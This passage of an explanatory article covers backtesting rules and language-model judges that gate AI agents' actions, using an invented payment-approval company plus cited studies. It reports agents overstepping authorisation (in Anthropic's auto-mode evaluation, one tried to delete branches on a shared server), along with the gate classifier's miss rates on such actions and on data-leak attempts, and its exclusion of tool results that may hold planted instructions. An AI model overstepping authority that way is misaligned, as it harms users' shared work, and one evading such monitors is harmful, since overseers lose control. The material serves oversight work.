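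A Google engineer, Deepti Sehrawat, told Help Net Security that verdicts may vary because the judge is probabilistic. She recommended reviewing verdicts before relying on them, using dry run mode, which logs verdicts on live calls without enforcing them. She also advised that the agent's instructions include any fact a policy depends on, such as the date of the earnings release. A replay needs those instructions as they stood when the agent acted. If an analyst replayed March's emails with October's instructions, the judge might conclude that March's results were already public.

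Part of the variation arises because language models choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most likely word, but small differences in how the provider's computers group and round calculations can still change the result. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models pick the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict on the same question. Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

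That figure probably overstates the problem for most governance rules. Yagubyan chose pairs of good answers that were hard to separate, whereas most payments are easy to judge. The instability was also concentrated in a minority of questions. For each model, at least half of the questions had a rate of 6 percent or less, and roughly a third had no variation. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of how safely models respond in conversations that include images, a judge scored the same responses three times and the scores barely changed. A company therefore has to measure how much its own judge varies on its own log.

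The simplest way to measure noise is to replay the current rule twice and count the differences between the runs. Suppose the invented company's judge changes its verdict between two runs on 1 percent of payments. Over 10,000 payments, that produces about 100 differences, compared with 130 under the proposed payment rule. An analyst who skipped this step could mistake the noise for an effect of the new rule.

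Kaptein and colleagues want to avoid the problem by requiring rules to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same decision. They would still let a model judge an action, but would record its verdict as a step in the episode for a fixed rule to read. An auditor could then reproduce past decisions from the log. For a proposed rule, however, the log contains no verdicts yet, so the analyst still has to run the model.

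### Pinning the judge

When comparing two rules, the analyst should hold everything else about the judge constant, including the exact model version, the temperature, the instructions around the rule, and the way the software extracts a verdict from the model's reply. Changing the model can change the verdict even when the rule stays the same. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared six widely used models on about 350 safety prompts and found that they often gave contrasting verdicts on the same input.

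The wording of the rule has to stay fixed too. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested judges that read a record of an agent's actions together with a written safety policy, much as a gate's judge does. They ran each case three times with identical wording to measure how much the verdicts ordinarily vary. Then they reworded the policies without changing their meaning, for instance by moving the exceptions to the front, and had three people confirm that each version was equivalent. With four small models as judges, rewording changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the ordinary variation. A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no change beyond that variation.

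If an administrator makes small edits to a model-judged rule after a successful backtest, the result may no longer hold, and she should run the backtest again with the new wording. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that records how someone tested a judge, including the model version, the number of repeated runs and the date. Every backtest of a model-judged rule should have a similar record.

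A company using a hosted judge may not control the model version. The sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* contains the verdict, the reason and the token count, but no model version. A company comparing March's verdicts with June's could not tell from such entries alone whether the judge had changed. It can reduce the problem by running both rules on the same day, payment by payment, and by having the judge recheck a fixed set of old payments every week to see whether its verdicts change.

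By default, Google's system also checks whether each tool call matches what the user asked for, and it can deny a call that breaks no written rule. To measure a new rule's effect alone, an administrator can turn this check off for the test or use the recorded reasons to count its denials separately.

### Repeating runs and reporting disagreement

Yagubyan found that a majority vote of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 95 percent of the time, on average. Easier cases need fewer runs. If each run independently has a 10 percent chance of giving the minority verdict, a majority vote of five gives that wrong verdict less than 1 percent of the time. If the chance is 45 percent, a majority vote of 11 still gives it 37 percent of the time. The judge's verdicts on such a payment are almost evenly split, and adding runs does little to fix that. The analyst should list the payment as disputed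 and ask whether the rule is too vague.

An average can hide disagreement among a judge's repeated verdicts. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a common measure of agreement, the share of matching pairs among five verdicts on each item. Five verdicts make ten pairs, so if one verdict differs from the other four, six of the ten pairs match. Suppose the invented company's judge gives the same verdict all five times on 9,900 payments and splits four to one on the other 100. Average agreement is 99.6 percent, but the 100 disputed payments could outnumber those that the new rule affects. It is more informative to report how many payments the judge always allowed, always stopped, and split on, and to list the last group.

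The backtest should run the judge as many times per action as the live gate will. A gate that runs the judge once will be less consistent than a backtest that takes the majority of 11 runs. If the judge denies a payment in three runs out of five, the majority vote counts it as stopped, but a gate that runs the judge once would let it through about 40 percent of the time. The analyst can allow for this by counting that payment as 0.6 of a stop when she estimates the reviewers' workload.

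Repeated runs cost money. The judge in Google's sample entry used 1,859 tokens on one refund. At that rate, judging 10,000 payments five times under each of two rules would take about 186 million tokens. The company can reduce both the cost and the variation by using fixed conditions wherever possible. In one of Google's examples, the judge enforces a refund limit of $75, which ordinary software can do exactly and almost for free. In the invented company, a fixed condition could select payments over $1,000 to new payees, so the judge would read only those 150 invoices.

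## Judging the result: false alarms, misses and rules fitted to the past

Replaying the proposed payment rule gave the invented company a list of 130 payments that the two rules treat differently, 120 newly stopped and 10 newly allowed. The list doesn't show which rule is better, because stopping a payment is useful only if something was wrong with it, and the gate's decisions don't show whether anything was. Commercial tools have the same limitation. Alloy, whose software screens customers and transactions, lets clients rerun up to 5,000 past cases through a new version of their rules and charts how the share marked "Suspicious" or "Denied" has changed. A client who sees denials rise still has to find out whether the extra denials blocked fraudsters or ordinary customers.

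### Scoring the payment rule

Suppose the invented company finds that 50 of the 9,960 payments its current rule let through were fraudulent, and that 30 of those 50 are among the 120 newly stopped payments.

| Invented example: payments that the current rule let through | Fraudulent | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposed rule holds** | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| **Proposed rule lets through** | 20 | 9,820 | 9,840 |
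| **Total** | 50 | 9,910 | 9,960 |

The manager can now calculate how good the rule's new stops are:

- **Share of stops that are right** (statisticians call it precision): 30 of 120, or 25 percent.
- **Share of harm caught** (recall): 30 of 50, or 60 percent. The other 20 frauds are misses, so the miss rate is 40 percent.
- **False-alarm rate**: 90 of 9,910 harmless payments, or 0.9 percent.

These figures are easy to confuse because each divides by a different total. The rule stops fewer than 1 percent of harmless payments, which is its false-alarm rate, but three in four of its stops are mistakes. Harmless payments outnumber frauds by about 200 to one, so even that small share of them outnumbers the frauds the rule catches.

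Overall accuracy is misleading here because it favors a rule that stops nothing over the proposed rule. The proposed rule decides correctly on 9,850 of the 9,960 payments, or 98.9 percent. A rule that stopped nothing would be right about all 9,910 harmless payments, or 99.5 percent of the total.

The rule does well against the manager's prediction for workload (at most 3 percent false alarms) but badly against her prediction for harm (at least 80 percent caught). But the table leaves out the 40 payments that the current rule held, some of which may also have been fraudulent.

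### Payments that were never made

The proposed rule would release 10 of those 40 payments. Suppose the reviewers rejected all 10. The company never made the payments, so nobody can look up how they turned out. If a reviewer had approved one, the log could show whether the supplier was genuine.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases him, so the known outcomes come only from defendants whom judges thought safe enough to release. These defendants are not a random sample, and a new decision rule may behave quite differently on the rest.

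The problem arises only when a new rule would allow something that was stopped in the past. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes advising a company that wanted AI to help decide on small loans. If the AI system would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the company could check that decision because it knew whether the borrower had repaid. It had no repayment record for loans that officers had refused but the system would have approved. Likewise, the company testing the payment rule can score the 120 newly stopped payments but not the 10 newly allowed ones.

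It can still work out the best and worst cases. The 30 payments that both rules hold matter too, since any fraud among them counts as caught. Let *a* be the number of frauds among the 10 newly allowed payments and *b* the number among those 30:

```
share of all fraud caught by the proposed rule = (30 + b) / (50 + a + b)

best case:   a = 0,  b = 30    60 / 80 = 75 percent
worst case:  a = 10, b = 0     30 / 60 = 50 percent
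```

The proposed rule misses its 80 percent target even in the best case, so the harm prediction failed whatever the rejected payments were. The other half of the prediction, that the rule would catch more fraud than the current one, held. The current rule catches *a* + *b* frauds and the proposed rule catches 30 + *b*, which is at least 20 more.

Counting money instead of payments could reverse that second result. The 30 newly caught frauds were for $2,500 or less each, so they total at most $75,000. The newly allowed payments have no upper limit. If two of them were padded invoices for $40,000 each, the proposed rule would lose more than it saved.

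D'Amour shows that the gap between the best and worst cases grows with the share of cases that the old system refused and the new one would accept. For the payment rule that share is 10 in 10,000, so the unknown outcomes add little uncertainty to the number of frauds. A rule that mainly loosened the limits would add much more. D'Amour was commenting on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who narrow the gap with a randomised trial of two decision methods in live use. In the loan example, two groups of officers could follow different guidelines. The more permissive group would lend to some borrowers whom the other group would refuse, which would show how such borrowers behave. The lender would lose money on some of these loans, as would a company that let a few doubtful payments through to learn their outcomes.

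### Labels from past reviewers

It is risky to fill the gap with the reviewers' own decisions, either by treating a rejected payment as fraudulent or by treating an approved one as harmless.

People may approve a request without checking it. Claude Code, a coding agent, by default asks its user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reports in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accept 93 percent of these requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve. If the invented company's reviewers have the same habit, some of the payments they approved were bad.

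Rejections can reflect a reviewer's prejudices. If reviewers distrust foreign suppliers and reject their invoices on slight grounds, a proposed rule that held every foreign invoice would score very well against those rejections. Adopting the rule because of that score would automate the prejudice. More data from the same reviewers wouldn't reveal the error. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes this point about diagnoses. If doctors diagnose a disease more often in one group, nobody can tell from the records alone whether the group is sicker or the doctors are biased. The remedies it lists include asking specialists, checking part of the data in more detail, and comparing the labels with another outcome. In the invented company, that outcome could be whether the supplier later proved it had delivered the goods.

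Health researchers also agreed, in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, that documentation should record who decided on the labels and how they made them, and flag labels at high risk of bias, such as those left to individual discretion. A payment log could record this in one extra field with values like "supplier complained", "reviewer's judgment" and "no complaint so far".

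The last of those values covers almost all of the 9,910 payments listed as harmless in the table. Some may be undetected frauds, and a random check finds few of them because fraud is rare. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example with 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so a grader who overlooked one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

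False alarms therefore take much less work to measure than misses. An investigator at the invented company can read all 120 newly stopped payments in a few days. The misses are among the 9,840 payments that both rules let through. If she checks 500 of those at random, each fraud she finds stands for about 20. Finding none would suggest that the rule catches 100 percent of the fraud, finding one 60 percent, and finding two 43 percent. She would do better to check a larger share of the payments that look suspicious and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results to match the whole log.

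### Reddit moderators and their filters

Volunteer moderators on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums, write keyword rules for a program called AutoModerator, which accounted for 58.9 percent of the content that moderators removed in 2021. *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with five moderators who write such rules. They had no way to estimate a rule's effect in advance, and two of them posted test messages from fake accounts. False alarms were hard to find even after a rule was in use, because a moderator had to search the logs or wait for an angry user to complain.

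*ModSandbox* (2023) describes a tool that shows which existing posts a draft rule would catch. Song and colleagues tested it with 20 moderators and 595 posts from a forum about careers in computing. One task was to write a rule that would catch posts asking how to get a computing job without a relevant degree. All 20 moderators started with a basic system that let them browse and search the posts. Ten then switched to the new tool, which also pointed out likely misses and false alarms, while the other ten used the basic system again.

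In the group that later got the tool, the first drafts for this task caught from 6 to 552 of the 595 posts. The moderator whose rule caught 552 cut that to 108 after using the tool. All six moderators whose drafts caught more than 50 posts narrowed them, and the other four widened theirs. In the comparison group, six of the ten moderators changed nothing on either task when they got a second chance, and told the researchers they were already satisfied. Seeing a rule's effects on real posts gets people to revise it.

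It is harder to tell whether the revised rules were more accurate, because the researchers could not get reliable labels. Two people marked which posts a good rule should catch, and they disagreed too often. One thought that any post about the value of a coding bootcamp belonged in the category, and the other didn't. Their kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.45 on this task and 0.67 on the supposedly more objective task of finding posts about Covid-19. The researchers therefore did not score the moderators' rules against the labels. Instead, they report that the rules of moderators who used the tool caught more similar sets of posts, but they warn that people can also agree by making the same mistake.

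Kappa is useful for this kind of labelling because it subtracts the agreement two people would reach by chance. In an example from Jarmak, two graders both pass 85 items out of 100, both fail 5, and disagree on the other 10. They agree on 90 percent of the items, but since each passes 90 percent of them, chance alone would produce 82 percent agreement. Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.44. Two graders who pass everything agree 100 percent of the time without showing that either can spot a failure. In a payment log where 99.5 percent of entries are harmless, plain agreement between two labellers is very weak evidence that they can spot the harmful ones.

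### Anthropic's test of auto mode

Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude Code's "auto mode" is a rare case of a gate for AI agents being scored on labeled, logged actions. Auto mode replaces most permission requests with a classifier, a language model that decides whether each action may run. Anthropic tested a version that ran on its Claude Sonnet 4.6 model.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Reading files is always allowed, and so is editing files inside the project, because the user can review and undo those edits. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of earlier tool calls, which might contain planted instructions. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs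 towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

Anthropic ran it on three sets of actions. The first row of the table covers tool calls that Anthropic employees generated in ordinary work. The actions Anthropic calls "overeager" were real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server.

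| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces the false alarms on 10,000 calls from about 850 to about 40, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not give permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

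The 17 percent miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4 percent false alarm rate because it is based on only 52 overeager actions, of which the classifier missed about nine. The 95 percent Wilson confidence interval runs from 9 to 30 percent, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in eleven to nearly one in three. The same calculation for 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls gives 0.3 to 0.5 percent. Anthropic does not explain the first stage's 6.6 percent, which doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52.

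The interval accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic chose the 52 cases. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set excludes overeager actions that everyone overlooked. If those actions are also harder for a classifier to detect, the true miss rate is higher than 17 percent.

Anthropic also used these cases to tune the system's first stage, and it used its set of overeager actions to compare versions that saw more or less of the session. This was a sensible use of scarce data, but a system tends to score slightly better on cases that helped shape its design than on new ones.

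The published figures also don't give the share of stops that are right, because the false alarms and the misses come from separate sets. That share depends on how common overeager actions are in real work. If one call in 1,000 were overeager, 10,000 calls would contain 10 overeager ones. The classifier would stop about eight of them, along with 40 harmless calls, so only 17 percent of its stops would be right. If one call in 100 were overeager, the share would be 68 percent.

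Anthropic calls the 17 percent "the honest number" and compares auto mode with what the user would otherwise do. If the user had switched off all permission requests, auto mode stops most of the overeager actions that used to go through. It is arguably a step back for a user who reads every request carefully, and Anthropic does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

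### The best of many useless rules

The manager at the invented company will want to improve her rule because it caught only 60 percent of the fraud, and she can find many ways to do so in the log. She might notice that 8 of the 20 misses arrived on a Friday and add "or any payment on a Friday over $800". In the extreme, she could write a rule that lists the invoice numbers of the 50 known frauds. That rule would catch all of them with no false alarms, but it would catch no fraud the next year because the new invoices would have different numbers. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means that a rule matches the accidents of one set of records instead of patterns that will recur.

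Nobody would adopt the list of invoice numbers, but trying many plausible rules and keeping the best has a similar effect. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out how large the effect is for trading strategies. Suppose someone tries *N* strategies, all worthless, whose scores vary by chance around zero with a standard deviation of one. The expected score of the best is approximately:

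```
(1 − γ) · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N)  +  γ · Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))
```

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Traders usually measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a risk-free asset divided by how much the returns vary. For 10 strategies the formula gives 1.57, so someone who tests 10 worthless strategies on one year of prices should expect the best of them to show a Sharpe ratio of 1.57, even though its true value is zero.

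The same formula works for payment rules. Suppose the analyst tests rules that have nothing to do with fraud, such as "hold the payment if the invoice number ends in 7". Each such rule holds a tenth of all payments, so on average it catches a tenth of the 50 frauds, or 5. The number caught varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.1.

| Useless rules tried (invented example) | Frauds that the best one catches, on average | Share of the 50 frauds |
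|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10% |
| 10 | about 8 | 17% |
| 100 | about 10 | 21% |
| 1,000 | about 12 | 24% |

After 100 tries, the analyst has a rule that seems to find fraud at twice the rate of random selection, and she may well think of a reason why fraudsters would favor the number 7. On next year's payments, the rule will do no better than random selection, which finds fraud 10 percent of the time.

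A longer log reduces the effect. With 500 frauds instead of 50, the best of 100 useless rules would catch about 13 percent. Bailey and colleagues use this to calculate how many variations a researcher should try at most. A researcher who tries more than 45 independent variations on five years of data is almost certain to find a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 in the backtest. With two years of data, the maximum is seven. Similar variations count for less, so testing limits of $1,000, $1,050 and $1,100 is closer to one try than to three. Few people count the rules they try, but readers can't judge the risk in a backtest unless it reports that number.

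### Testing on a later period

The usual defence is to write the rule using one part of the log and test it on another. The invented company could let the manager study the payments from January to September and keep October to December for the test. A later period is better than a random selection because frauds come in campaigns. If one gang sent 12 fake invoices in May, a random split would put some of them in each part, and a rule fitted to that gang would pass the test. Testing on later months also matches how the rule will be used, since it will be applied to payments made after it was written.

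The later period becomes a weaker test the more people use it. Suppose a poor rule has a 10 percent chance of passing the October to December test by luck. If the manager changes a detail and tries again after each failure, and the attempts are independent, she has a 65 percent chance of at least one lucky pass in 10 attempts. Bailey and colleagues object that holding out data doesn't account for how many versions the researcher tried, and that she often had access to the whole dataset anyway. A manager who handled December's frauds herself already knows about them when she writes the rule.

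They describe a stricter version used by two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results six months later, on data that did not yet exist. The invented company could do this easily. The manager would fix the wording of the rule on 1 October, and in the new year an analyst would replay it over the payments made since then, after allowing some weeks for frauds to come to light. If the rule failed and the manager rewrote it, the next test would need a new quarter of payments.

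When harm is rare, a held-out period may contain too few cases to show precisely how much of it a rule catches. A quarter of the invented company's log would contain about 12 frauds. If the rule caught 7 of them, or 58 percent, the 95 percent interval would run from 32 to 81 percent. The manager could not tell from that quarter alone whether the rule meets her 80 percent target or catches only a third of the frauds.

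### A pass mark set in advance

With a fixed cut-off, a small difference due to chance can decide whether a rule passes. The manager said her rule would fail if it caught under 80 percent. But a rule that catches 80 percent of fraud in the long run will, by chance, catch fewer than 40 out of 50 cases about 42 percent of the time. So she also has to decide beforehand how large a shortfall she will attribute to chance.

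Bank regulators already have a way to judge backtests. Each day, large banks use models to estimate a loss that their actual trading losses should exceed on only one day in 100. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *CA-9.6 Backtesting* describes the usual check, which compares these estimates with the bank's actual results over 250 business days. Each day when the loss exceeds the estimate is an "exception", and an accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average over that period.

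Under the international Basel rules, which the BIS (Bank for International Settlements) publishes, the number of exceptions puts the bank in a zone:

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in the capital requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

The boundaries come from binomial probabilities, which also describe the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. According to the BIS, an accurate model has exactly five exceptions in 6.7 percent of samples. Summing the binomial probabilities gives five or more exceptions in about 11 percent of samples, and ten or more in roughly one in 4,000. A bank in the red zone therefore almost certainly has a bad model. A green-zone result is much weaker evidence of a good one, because a model whose losses exceed the estimate on two days in 100, twice as often as they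 should, would still land there 44 percent of the time.

The amber zone is for results that either an accurate or an inaccurate model could easily produce. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the Saudi central bank's version of the text, encourages a bank in this zone to present more information about its model. It also says that anyone using a different sample size should recalculate the boundaries.

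Out of the invented company's 50 frauds, a rule that truly catches 80 percent will catch 36 or more about 94 percent of the time, so the recalculated green zone could start at 36. The same rule will catch 31 or fewer only once in 400 times, so the red zone could be 31 and below. If a rule caught 32 to 35, the manager would wait for more data. Her rule caught 30, which is in the red zone, so it fails even with a generous allowance for luck.

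Basel's test counts only the days when the model underestimated the loss, so a bank could get a perfect score by predicting a huge loss every day. Banks have a reason not to do this, because higher predicted losses would require them to hold more capital. A payment rule has no similar deterrent against flagging too many payments, so any minimum for fraud caught has to be combined with the manager's 3 percent limit on false alarms.

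### Rankings from replay in FORESIGHT-9

A company may use replay to choose between several candidate rules, but the rule that does best on past records may not do best later. *FORESIGHT-9* (Luo, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem for AI trading agents, and the result was discouraging.

Luo and colleagues compared four agents, built from two designs and two language models. Each agent developed its trading methods on market data from 2020 to July 2026. The researchers then froze what each agent had learned, replayed the agents over those same years, and ranked them by return. Next they ran the agents through nine invented futures that stretch to the end of 2035, with crises such as a pandemic or a blockade of oil shipments, and ranked them again in each.

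The agent that ranked first in the replay ranked first in only one of the nine futures, and its median rank was fourth out of four. Across the futures, the replay correctly ordered 17 of 54 pairs of agents, while random guessing would average 27. Luo and colleagues also report the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Its median was −0.80 and its mean −0.42, but it ranged from −1 in one future to +0.8 in another.

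The study is little more than a warning. Its futures are artificial stress scenarios that a team of AI agents devised, so they are no substitute for real later records. Luo and colleagues tested only four agents, ran each once per future, and claim no statistical significance. They also replayed the agents on the data the agents had learned from, which risks overfitting, but they did so deliberately to see whether the ranking would hold. The agents also kept learning during the futures, whereas a rule such as a $1,000 payment limit stays the same until somebody changes it.

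A more practical lesson is that an agent could make a good profit and still do worse than a method that needs no AI. One of the simple strategies run alongside the agents divided the money equally among 15 investments and restored the balance every ten trading days. It beat the agents in 31 of 36 runs.

The invented company should likewise compare its proposed rule with an alternative. The obvious one is to keep the current rule and lower its limit to $1,000 for every payee. That would catch the same 30 frauds, plus any in that range involving known payees, and would still hold the 10 large payments that the proposed rule releases. It would also send reviewers many more harmless invoices from long-standing suppliers. If the extra work turned out to be small, the condition about new payees would not be worth having.

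## What happens after the rule intervenes

The scores so far treat each logged payment as a separate event, but an agent's next step depends on what happened to its last one. If the gate had stopped the fifth payment in a run, the agent might have handled the sixth differently or never made it.

Suppose a fake supplier in the invented company's log received $1,800 in March and then sent a $9,000 invoice in April, which a reviewer rejected under the current rule. In the replay, the proposed rule holds the March payment but lets the April payment through, because the log shows that the company has already paid the supplier. The replay therefore lists the April payment as newly allowed. But if a reviewer had rejected the March payment, the supplier would still have been new in April, and the proposed rule would have held the April payment too.

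The first difference is the first step in an episode where the proposed rule decides differently from the current one. The log shows what would have happened under either rule up to that step, but afterward it records a sequence of events that would not have occurred under the proposed rule.

### How quickly a log stops applying

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that if no gate intervened while an agent's log was being recorded, even a larger log can't establish what the agent would do after a block. The proof compares two systems that run for two steps each. When nothing blocks them, they propose the same actions and a judge gives those actions the same scores, so no one can tell the systems apart from their logs and scores. When a gate blocks the first step, one system ends safely and the other proposes a new violation.

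Ray also ran an agent on the same tasks without a gate and with each of two gates. With each gate, the agent caused no harm on some tasks where it caused harm without one, but it caused harm on a smaller number of tasks where it otherwise caused none. Part of that difference may be chance variation between runs.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured this chance variation separately. The experiment switched agents that fix software faults to another model partway through an episode, which may disturb an agent more than a refusal would. For each logged episode, Gonuguntla rebuilt the agent's environment at a chosen step by rerunning the recorded commands, then let either the new model or the original one continue. The runs with the original model served as controls, because any departure from the log in those runs came from chance or from an imperfect rebuild.

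After an early switch, the agent followed the log for only 3 to 8 percent of the remaining actions before first departing from it. The controls also departed from the log, to a degree that depended on the model and the software serving it. One model's early controls followed the log for 74 percent of the remaining actions on average, and the other's for 27 percent. This was a small pilot with two models from one family, which solved at most 3 percent of the tasks. The size of the effect may not carry over to other agents, but the need for controls should, because without them an analyst can't separate a rule's effect from ordinary variation.

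### Sorting episodes at the first difference

The method that Zhao and colleagues propose uses the log for as much of the answer as it can support. The company first declares the new rule, how it will value a stopped episode, and what result would lead it to approve the rule. An analyst then replays each episode to its first difference and sorts it into one of three cases:

- **The rules agree throughout.** The episode would have gone the same way, so the analyst reads its outcome from the log.
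- **The new rule ends the episode.** The log shows any harm done before the stop, and the company's declared value covers what comes after.
- **The agent carries on after a refusal.** The log can't show what the agent would have done next.

The probability of harm under the new rule is the sum of three parts:

```
P(harm under the new rule)

  =  P(rules agree throughout, and harm occurs)     from the log
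  +  P(rule ends the episode, and harm occurs)      from the log and the declared value
  +  P(agent carries on, and harm occurs)           needs other evidence
```

Each part is a share of all episodes. If the rules agree throughout in 80 percent of episodes, and 5 percent of those episodes are harmful, the first part is 0.80 × 0.05, or 0.04. The same sum gives the chance of other outcomes, such as the agent completing its task.

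The made-up episode from the discussion of harm timing, with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, can fall into any of the three cases. The current gate runs every call. A new gate that acted only on scores above 0.98 would never act here, so the rules would agree throughout and the logged outcome would stand. A gate that acts above 0.94 would intervene at the third call. The result then depends on what that gate does and on when the harm occurred:

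| What the gate does at the third call | Second call caused the harm | Fourth call caused the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the episode | Harmful | Harmless, if the company counts no harm after a stop |
| Refuses the call and lets the agent continue | Harmful | Unknown |

The bottom right cell is unknown because the agent made its fourth call after the third had run. If the third call had been refused, the agent might have proposed something else, harmful or not.

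Whether the proposed payment rule ends the episode depends on what the invented company's agent does when a payment goes to a human. If the agent hands over the whole run, the episode ends. If it moves on to the next invoice while it waits, the episode continues, and the log can't show what would have happened next. The company needs to know which its agent does before interpreting the replay.

### What a stopped episode is worth

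If the current gate has never ended an episode, the log has no examples of what follows a stop. In their tests, Zhao and colleagues treated a stopped episode as a failed task, counted the harm and cost up to the stop, and added no harm after it.

What a replay assumes happens after a stop can affect its estimate of harm. In one log of 1,000 episodes, replay put harm under a stopping gate at 3.9 percent. The gate would have stopped 372 episodes before any harm occurred. If a share *p* of those later led to harm anyway, the total would be 0.039 + 0.372*p*, which stays below 10 percent only if *p* is under about 16 percent. Live runs with the gate gave 3.0 percent, which agrees with the replay within the margin the researchers had set. But these runs also ended at the stop, so they didn't test what happens afterwards.

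In the invented company, staff could cause harm after the gate intervenes. If the gate ends a run with eight invoices unpaid, someone may pay them by hand to avoid late fees, and one of them may be fake. The company can estimate how often this happens from earlier times staff took over.

### The two assumptions

The method assumes that the model, the tools, the users and their requests stay as they were in the log, apart from the effects of the rule. This assumption would fail if a provider updated the model without changing its name, or if a new invoicing system sent the agent different information.

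The backtest also assumes that the agent does not anticipate the rule and behaves as it did in the log until the gate first acts. Telling the agent about the gate in its instructions can break this assumption, because the agent may then act differently before the gate has stopped anything.

The company can't confirm either assumption from the old log, which contains no episodes recorded after the change. It needs other grounds, such as a fixed model version and unchanged instructions. If it knows that one assumption is false, it has to account for the extra change separately.

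### Why a stricter rule is easier to test

An analyst can use a log made under a permissive rule to test a stricter rule that ends episodes. The stricter rule only cuts the logged episode short, so everything before the cut is already in the record. The analyst can test many versions of the rule on the same log. If the invented company's gate had let through every payment up to $2,500, the analyst could replay limits of $1,000, $1,500 and $2,000.

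A log made under a strict rule can't be used to find out what would have happened under a looser one. Each run ends or takes a different course where the strict rule intervened, so the log doesn't contain the results of the action the looser rule would have allowed, or anything the agent would have done with those results. In the invented example, the company therefore has no record of the outcomes of the 10 newly allowed payments or of how those runs would have continued.

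Zhao and colleagues therefore advise companies to record their logs under the most permissive gate that is safe. Safety matters because a company that raised its payment limit only to collect better records might lose money to fraud. Even a log made under the most permissive gate does not record what happens after a stricter rule refuses an action and lets the agent carry on.

### Worst-case bounds

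The best and worst cases already worked out for the payments that the current rule held are an example of worst-case bounds, which the economist Charles Manski developed in 1990 for estimating treatment effects. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains the simplest version, in which an outcome such as recovery either happens or doesn't. The data show what share of treated people recovered, but not what share of untreated people would have recovered with treatment. Manski set that unknown share first to 0 and then to 1, which gives the widest range the data allow.

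For a new rule, the unknown outcomes are those of the runs that would continue after a refusal. Suppose the invented company replays a rule over 2,000 runs and finds that the rule would have refused a payment in 100 of them. Of those 100 runs, 10 had caused harm before the point of refusal, and 19 of the other 1,900 were harmful.

```
best case:    (19 + 10) / 2,000         =  1.45 percent
worst case:   (19 + 10 + 90) / 2,000    =  5.95 percent
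```

If we ignore chance variation, the log alone is enough for a company to approve the rule if it tolerates harm in 6 percent of runs, but not enough for it to decide if it tolerates only 3 percent.

The range is fairly narrow because the rule seldom acts. In studies of treatments, worst-case ranges are often too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that they often include zero, so the data don't show whether the treatment has any effect. Cochran used worst-case ranges for missing survey answers in 1953 but gave them up because the results were often very conservative.

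Longer episodes also widen the range of possible harm rates, because each step is another chance for the rule to act. Zhao and colleagues tested a gate that allows retries on a log of 600 episodes of up to 40 steps. They found that the gate agreed with the log at the first step in 77 percent of episodes, and at every step in 57 percent. Over all 40 steps, the possible rate of harm ranged from 4.3 to 47.3 percent.

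An analyst can narrow the range by adding assumptions. One textbook assumption is that a treatment never harms anyone. For a rule, this would mean that a refusal never turns a harmless run into a harmful one. Suppose 40 of the invented company's 100 affected runs were harmful in the log. The worst case would then be 59 harmful runs out of 2,000, or 2.95 percent, just within the limit for the company that tolerates 3 percent. But Ray's reruns included tasks that caused harm only when the gate was on, so the company would need evidence before relying on this assumption.

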